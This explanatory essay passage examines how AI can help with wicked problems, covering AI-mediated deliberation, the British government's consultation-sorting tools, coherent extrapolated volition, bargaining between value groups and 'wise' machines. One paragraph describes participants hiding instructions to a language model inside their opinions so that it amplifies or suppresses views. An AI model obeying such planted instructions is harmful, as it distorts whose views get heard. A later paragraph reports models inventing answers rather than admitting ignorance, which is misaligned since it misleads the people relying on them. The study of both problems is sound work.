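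Other criticisms concern how much people trust the AI. In a letter to *Science*, which MINT Research summarises in *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may trust it because they think it is more objective than it is, without understanding choices such as the ranking method. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that some groups may be much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. If those groups stay away, the statement will reflect only the common ground of the people who took part.

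Participants can also try to steer a language model by hiding instructions to it in what looks like an opinion, so that it amplifies one view or suppresses another. A human mediator would just find such an instruction odd. One of the studies in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines this tactic. Models that reason before answering resist it better.

People still write the opinions and choose the winner, but whoever sets the question strongly influences both. In DeepMind's experiments, a language model generated the questions from examples, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández accepts that a group could choose its own questions. The Mill Street residents would probably write a quite different statement if the council asked how children should get to school rather than whether to close the street.

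All this takes up people's time, and *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators have reduced the work of mediating but not the work of taking part. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Some of the groundwork exists. Using data from Brazil's 2022 election, Gudiño-Rosero found that language models could predict a person's policy preferences more accurately than the assumption that everyone backs their own side's whole programme. But if Rittel was right that people work out what the problem is by arguing about it, a representative would take over the part of the process that people most need to do themselves. A model trained on what a shopkeeper said last year can only guess what she would think after hearing how few of her customers drive.

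### Clusters of opinion

Polis, an online platform for large consultations, lets participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike rather than looking for a single statement. Suppose 1,000 people discuss Mill Street and fall into two groups, one of 600 and one of 400. The table shows what share of them agrees with each statement.

| Statement | Group of 600 | Group of 400 | Everyone |
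|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street permanently | 10% | 90% | 42% |
| Close it in August only | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Build a crossing outside the school | 80% | 85% | 82% |

An ordinary poll would report 42% support for each of the permanent and August closures. The clusters show that only the permanent closure divides the town into two camps. They also show a measure that both camps want, which the council could carry out next month.

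Agreement on the crossing could also become a way to avoid the argument about closing the street. If the council's report opens with that agreement, readers may think the dispute is over, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A small group may not show up in the results at all. Twenty wheelchair users who vote like the shopkeepers on most statements will probably end up in the shopkeepers' cluster, which could hide their separate worry about parking.

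Votes don't record people's reasons, so organisers have begun to add summaries by language models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. In one part, the models summarised 1,000 opinions about US tariffs. The summaries were worse at representing people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question about how AI had changed people's lives, this gap was about 0.02. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by about 0.07 in their overall scores.

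Many of those people held quite common views and only felt outnumbered, so the researchers also picked out opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these opinions less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04, while groups chosen at random showed almost no gap. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because a trained model did the scoring, and its ratings matched people's only moderately well. Some gap is to be expected, since a short summary has to leave something out and the rarest points are the easiest to drop.

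Organisers can limit the damage by publishing the votes and original statements beside the summary. They should also ask the smaller groups whether the summary represents their views accurately.

### Sorting consultation responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. It has built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. The software proposes a list of themes for each question, the policy team edits the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, describes a test on a consultation about reforming health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

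The main measure was the F1 score, which falls when themes are missed or wrongly added. If Consult assigns themes A and B and a reviewer thinks that A, B and C apply, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and two reviewers gave identical themes 65% of the time. The team concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process.

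The comparison favours Consult because the reviewers saw its answers first and corrected them. Two people who edit the same draft usually end up closer to the draft than to each other. If each reviewer independently leaves 73% of the responses unchanged, both will leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time. The reviewers agreed more often than that, presumably because they noticed some of the same mistakes. But the test can't show what they would have written without seeing Consult's answers.

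A second British tool has had a fairer test. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, compared the tool's output with the work of analysts who had not seen it and the judgements of reviewers who had, and found it accurate. Google, whose models the tool uses, puts its accuracy at "up to 90%" on various measures, which is hard to interpret without a breakdown by measure. The department estimates that the tool cuts the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70% (Huseyin, 2026, *DfT aims to save up to 70% by using AI*).

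Consult's errors were mostly omissions. Reviewers added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498. These corrections barely changed the ranking of the most common themes, which moved by half a place on average. However, that check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. With 5,000 responses, a point that 200 people had made would not count. The team reasoned that rare themes matter less to the overall interpretation, which is true if the department wants to know what most people think. But a consultation can also alert officials to a harm they had not foreseen, and perhaps only 200 people are in a position to describe it.

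The team found no difference in accuracy between disabled respondents and others, which is reassuring for a consultation on disability benefits. But the policy team has the final say over the list of themes, which is less reassuring. Officials proposing a reform could, without bad intent, merge a fear of losing income and a fear of being reassessed into "concerns about change". The language model would then accurately sort thousands of responses into that theme. Publishing the draft list and letting disability organisations amend it would be a simple safeguard.

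Reviewers could also mark a response as "none of the above" if it made a real point that no theme covered. They did so for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200 in the main phase of the test. Consult did not have that option. The team took the low figure as a sign that the list had missed no common theme, and they were probably right. If the problem is wicked, though, some of those 3,200 people may be arguing that the question should have been a different one. An official who spent a minute on each of their responses could read them all in about 53 hours.

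## Whether far more capable AI would change the answer

Much of the evidence on what AI can do with wicked problems comes from models that newer ones have surpassed, including those used in the reframing experiment and the Habermas Machine. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks. It is harder to say what a better model would do when three groups each want a different freeway.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists seven features that can prevent analytic techniques from solving a problem. The table applies them to the freeway. More capable AI would help a great deal with some of them and hardly at all with others.

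| Feature | In the freeway example | What a far more capable AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| The best answer takes too much computation | There are too many possible routes to compare | Compare far more of them |
| The situation lies far outside past experience | No similar city has built such a road | Reason better from distant cases |
| Nobody can list the outcomes or give them sensible probabilities | Shops and jobs may change in ways nobody has thought of | Think of more outcomes, without knowing that the list is complete |
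| The underlying process keeps changing | Travel habits shift over the road's lifetime | Notice the shift sooner |
| Tiny differences at the start grow large | One employer's move may revive or empty a district | Forecast slightly further ahead |
| The decision changes people's preferences | The road attracts residents who like it | Predict the change, but not settle whose preferences count |
| Conflicting values have no common scale | Homes against parkland | Describe what each choice would cost |

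Some limits on prediction are severe. If a small error in a forecast doubles every month, measuring today's situation a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten months.

Standing and irreversibility are not on the list, because neither stops anyone from finding an answer. A better forecast doesn't give an engineer any more authority to order the road. Greater capability does lower the risk of an irreversible mistake, and it may also produce options that a city can undo, such as a busway on an existing street. But people may trust a more capable system with larger decisions. If it errs a tenth as often on decisions ten times as large, the expected harm stays the same.

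### Whether wickedness depends on the solver

The economist Arnold Kling expects some wicked problems to remain however far computing advances. In *Wicked Problems Remain* (2024), he argues against the idea that chatbots have absorbed enough data to plan an economy, partly because they have only found patterns in text without understanding it. That reason looks weak now that AI systems prove previously unproved theorems, and a planner can use an accurate prediction whether or not the system understands it.

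His account of pattern matching is more useful. In Libertarian Guide's *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work*, which reprints more of the article, he uses lending as an example. Software compares past borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted, then looks for similar patterns in new applicants. This works because a lender can record whether each old loan was repaid, but there is no agreed way to label a city's past housing policies as successes or failures.

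Kling also makes Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning, that no authority can gather and process all the knowledge an economy depends on, which is scattered among its people. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about AI in a working paper, that AI planners could never collect enough data for accurate predictions. A baker, for example, may not know how much more she would pay for flour until the price rises and she has to decide. Nobody can collect that figure beforehand, although a good enough model of her might predict it.

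On the opposing view, a problem is wicked only relative to the power of whoever is trying to solve it, much as Herbert Simon thought about ill-structured problems. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) traces the economic version of this view to the 1930s, when socialists answered their critics by saying that better computing would make planning feasible. In Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument. The thought experiment *Max* considers whether an AI with no binding limits on its computing could run an economy better than markets do.

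Suppose Max could, because it knew what every household would buy at every price. Somebody would still have to decide whether a rich household's demand for a second home should count as much as a poor household's demand for a first one. A market weights each household's demand by how much it will pay. Max could copy the market or use some other rule, and its computing power would give no reason to prefer either. Those who think wickedness is relative are probably right about prediction and search, and many problems that look wicked today may turn out to have been mostly hard rather than wicked, but their argument does not apply to the choice of what to maximise.

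### Asking what people would want if they knew more

A bolder plan is to have the AI work out the goal itself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) describes the general idea of building a machine that discovers which goals people would want on reflection, instead of programming a moral theory into it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this approach indirect normativity.

Its best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute now called MIRI, proposed for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without helping him. A helpful machine would give him the box he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

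CEV does this for everyone alive, and supposes much more than better knowledge of the facts. The machine predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had kept developing under one another's influence. It then acts where those predicted wishes agree. This could remove some of the freeway dispute. If commuters would stop supporting route A once they learned that new traffic would fill it within five years, the machine need not count them as supporters.

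Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- *Spread* is high if the machine can't predict a person's wish, for example because it depends on which argument she happens to hear first.
- *Muddle* is high if her wishes contradict each other. She might complain about traffic if the city builds nothing and about noise if it builds the road.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her as she is now.

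If there is too much spread and muddle, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

CEV would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he had second thoughts about building these rules in from the start. Such caution seems a sensible default for a very powerful machine, but in the freeway case it would favour the householders over the commuters, because stopping the road would take less agreement than building it.

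### When the idealised people still disagree

According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, the machine should leave alone whatever people would still disagree about. Nearly everyone would want to stay alive, but they may never agree about pizza toppings, so the machine should protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. A city can't settle a dispute over a freeway this way, because everyone has to live with the same road or with none.

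The designers also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital favours everyone now alive, partly because this group is simple to agree on and partly because living people can protest if they are left out. Animals and the dead would count only if living people, on reflection, wanted them to. A reader commenting on the article lists rival rules, such as weighting people by their present influence or including future generations, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice. The machine can't choose among these rules by extrapolating people's wishes, because it would first need to know whose wishes to count.

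A kind of parliament could handle wishes that still conflict. Bostrom proposed this model for weighing rival moral theories. Its delegates bargain, and can use more of their influence on the issues they care about most. A small group that cared intensely about animals could protect them if everyone else hardly minded. But the bargain depends on what happens if talks fail, and in Bostrom's original version each delegate then has an equal chance of becoming dictator.

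Thomas Cederborg noticed what this would do if 1% of the delegates genuinely wanted to create a hell for everybody else. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to the others, an empty future is worth 0 and the hell is worth −100. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would prefer an empty future to the lottery, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for holding back. Yudkowsky accepts the objection and adds that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to build CEV.

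He had already worried in 2004 that 80% of people might, even after extrapolation, vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a list of rights because he expected at least three of any ten he wrote to be wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital describes a longer procedure in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors can veto the result. It also advises against using CEV for anyone's first very advanced AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead. These precautions are reasonable, but even this plan may then end with a person approving the outcome, and the rest of humanity could question how that person was chosen.

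### Agreement or bargaining

CEV would face fewer of these difficulties if people came to agree as they learned more. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to doubt this. People agree today about the value of health and wealth largely because both are useful for many different aims. As technology lets people pursue their aims more exactly, they may want increasingly different things. Someone who wants as much bliss as possible and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied can both support a hospital, but their ideal worlds would look quite different.

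People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and those whose views are close now may end up far apart after much more of it. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's errors of fact and logic, which would end some disputes. But people would choose advisers and methods of reflection to suit themselves, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. They might also ignore the advice. For example, someone may still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that endless reflection would make them spend the money differently.

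Forethought considers whether objective moral truths would lead people to agree. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people have little desire to follow them. If they don't exist, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same view.

This pessimism applies only partly to ordinary policy, which has a much lower standard to meet. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to achieve nearly the best possible future, while a city planning a road needs only one that people can tolerate.

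The essay is more hopeful about compromise, where greater capability might help most with conflicts of value. People who care about different things can trade. For example, someone who hates litter can agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering. Capable AI systems could search for such deals on everyone's behalf and help enforce them.

Suppose the city is about to build route A. Switching to B would raise the householders' total by 1.75 points, lower the commuters' by 0.5 and lower the park users' by 0.25. The householders might offer to help pay for a rail line and a new park. If the offer more than makes up for both other groups' losses and lowers the householders' total by less than 1.75 points, all three groups gain. Nobody has to compare one group's points with another's, because each group judges only its own position. A machine that could invent and check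 thousands of such packages might end a dispute that no choice of weights could settle.

If the city were instead about to build route C, both the commuters and the householders would gain from switching to B, while the park users would lose 1.5 points and need compensation. Who pays whom therefore depends on what the city will do without a deal, and somebody with authority has to decide that first.

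Bargaining has other dangers. Forethought warns that a person who doesn't care about animals could extract concessions from someone who does by threatening to mistreat the animals. If only a few people hold power, many values may have nobody to bargain for them. People with similar values can also have less to trade than people with different ones. Two groups that worship different gods and want the same hill for a temple may find it harder to reach a deal with each other than with a group that wants to protect a forest elsewhere.

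### Postponing the choice

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would leave the choice of humanity's long-term goals to people and delay it. They propose a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects suggestions for how long it should last, from centuries to a million years or more.

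The economist Robin Hanson thinks the plan would require something close to a world government. In excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, so preventing irreversible change would mean controlling far more than a few dangerous technologies. He adds that people might grow used to a static world, and that the reflection could go on forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, also argues that restricting physical progress could damage people's capacity for moral progress.

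Ord replied to part of this in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 essay. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology during the reflection. They would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence, and people could use narrower tools, such as theorem provers, in the meantime. He would ideally allow thousands of years for the reflection, because he thinks philosophy, politics and religion have brought dramatic moral progress over the last three thousand years without any formal plan.

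The reply answers the charge that everything would have to stand still, but every government and company able to build a superintelligence would still have to hold off building one. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports another objection, that making humanity safe may already require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance, which people were supposed to leave until the reflection.

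More time may not be enough either. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise it, and are easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible arguments. If this is right, a capable AI adviser could make people's reflection worse as easily as better. In January 2026, MacAskill wrote for Forethought that earlier generations' utopias look dystopian now and that ours would probably look abhorrent to our descendants. He prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia. *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes his definition of it as a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes.

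Nobody proposes a thousand years of reflection on homelessness, and it would not help a family that needs a home this winter. But a city can use the same idea on a small scale by trying measures it can undo, such as renting empty flats for a year, while people keep arguing about what to build.

### When time is running out

Some problems leave little room for delay. Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore and colleagues introduced the term "super wicked problem" in 2007, with climate change in mind, and developed it in a 2012 article. Such a problem has four extra marks:

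- Time is running out, and the problem gets harder to solve the longer people wait.
- No central authority controls it.
- The people trying to end it are also helping to cause it.
- Decision makers and the public favour short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm, which Levin and colleagues call hyperbolic discounting.

In its standard mathematical form, hyperbolic discounting also explains why people break their own plans. Suppose people value a benefit *D* years away at 1/(1 + *D*) of its full worth. They will take 100 now over 150 in a year, because the 150 seems worth only 75. If both benefits are ten years further away, they seem worth about 9.1 and 12.5, so people plan to wait for the larger one. When the ten years are up, they change their minds and take the 100. A government that discounts in this way could sincerely promise to cut emissions in ten years and then put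 it off again.

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applies the four marks to AI itself and identifies three problems that have them: the loss of jobs to automation, the military use of AI, and the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking people can. The problems affect one another; for example, mass unemployment might bring to power a government that abandons earlier agreements on AI safety. He also thinks cooperating on AI is harder than cooperating on climate change, where all parties would benefit.

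Gruetzemacher suggests that deciding what outcome people want from AGI may be a further super wicked problem, because no single future is best for everyone. He notes that some solutions might avoid defining the outcome explicitly, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) tries to do, but they would probably depend on how the AI works. A government that hoped to delegate AI policy to an advanced AI would therefore have to solve much of the problem first.

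Urgency favours delegating some of the work. If a machine can do in a week the forecasting, searching and drafting that used to take four years, a government facing a deadline should use it. But a faster machine would not create the missing central authority, since each country could still run its own system on its own goals and get a different plan.

Faster analysis may also tempt officials to cut public debate by making it look like the main obstacle. Suppose a city used to take four years for studies and one for hearings. If AI cuts the studies to a week, the hearings account for almost all of the remaining delay, but they still take one year. If they justified that delay before, faster studies are no reason to skip them.

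Whether to wait depends on both the cost of delay and the cost of a mistake. Suppose a year of checking and argument would cut the chance of a disastrous, irreversible choice from *p* to *q*, that the disaster would cost *L*, and that the delay costs *d*. Waiting is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *d*

Urgency is a good reason to delegate when *d* is large and people can undo the result, because then *L* is small. It is a much weaker reason to let a machine alter the atmosphere or write a constitution. Urgency may also raise *p*, since people in a hurry check less.

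The remedy that Levin and colleagues suggest for super wicked problems makes this harder. They want policymakers to look for measures that become self-reinforcing, so that later governments find them hard to abandon. This makes sense if the main danger is that people will keep breaking their promises. But a measure that is hard to abandon is also hard to correct, so an AI system that was good at designing such measures could make a mistake very hard to undo.

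### Machines that recognise when to stop optimising

A far more capable AI might do something other than optimise when faced with a wicked problem. Johnson and colleagues want to build "wise" machines that can recognise when a problem is intractable and change their strategy. They describe human wisdom as having two layers, with simple strategies for handling a problem, such as "avoid the worst case" or an analogy with an earlier one, and metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to manage those strategies.

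In this account, metacognition has three functions: seeking information that a strategy lacks, choosing between strategies that give conflicting advice, and checking whether the result makes sense. In the paper's example, a leading cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because she realises that the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Simple rules can do better than optimisation when data are scarce, since an optimiser may fit its answer too closely to chance patterns in the data.

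A wise machine asked for the best freeway route might notice that the three groups' rankings form a cycle. It could then stop looking for a winner and instead show what each group would lose, search for a compensation package, or suggest a busway that the city could later remove. This would be much better than returning the route that scored highest under weights someone had entered.

Such a machine is still partly a proposal. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Johnson and colleagues reported that models often invented answers instead of admitting ignorance, and struggled to understand their own goals and abilities. Newer models may have improved, and training can probably improve them further where researchers can check the answer, as they can with forecasts. A model's judgement that a dispute is about values is harder to check, because the two sides may disagree about that as well. A landlords'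 association may think tenants would accept its plan if they understood the housing market, while the tenants think they already understand it. The machine would send out more information if it agreed with the landlords, or open negotiations if it agreed with the tenants.

Another of the paper's examples has the same difficulty. A mother called Willa has children who are arguing bitterly about money, and she advises them to compromise for the sake of their relationship. Johnson and colleagues note that she should question her usual advice if one child is taking advantage of the other. But the children may be arguing about whether one of them is doing so.
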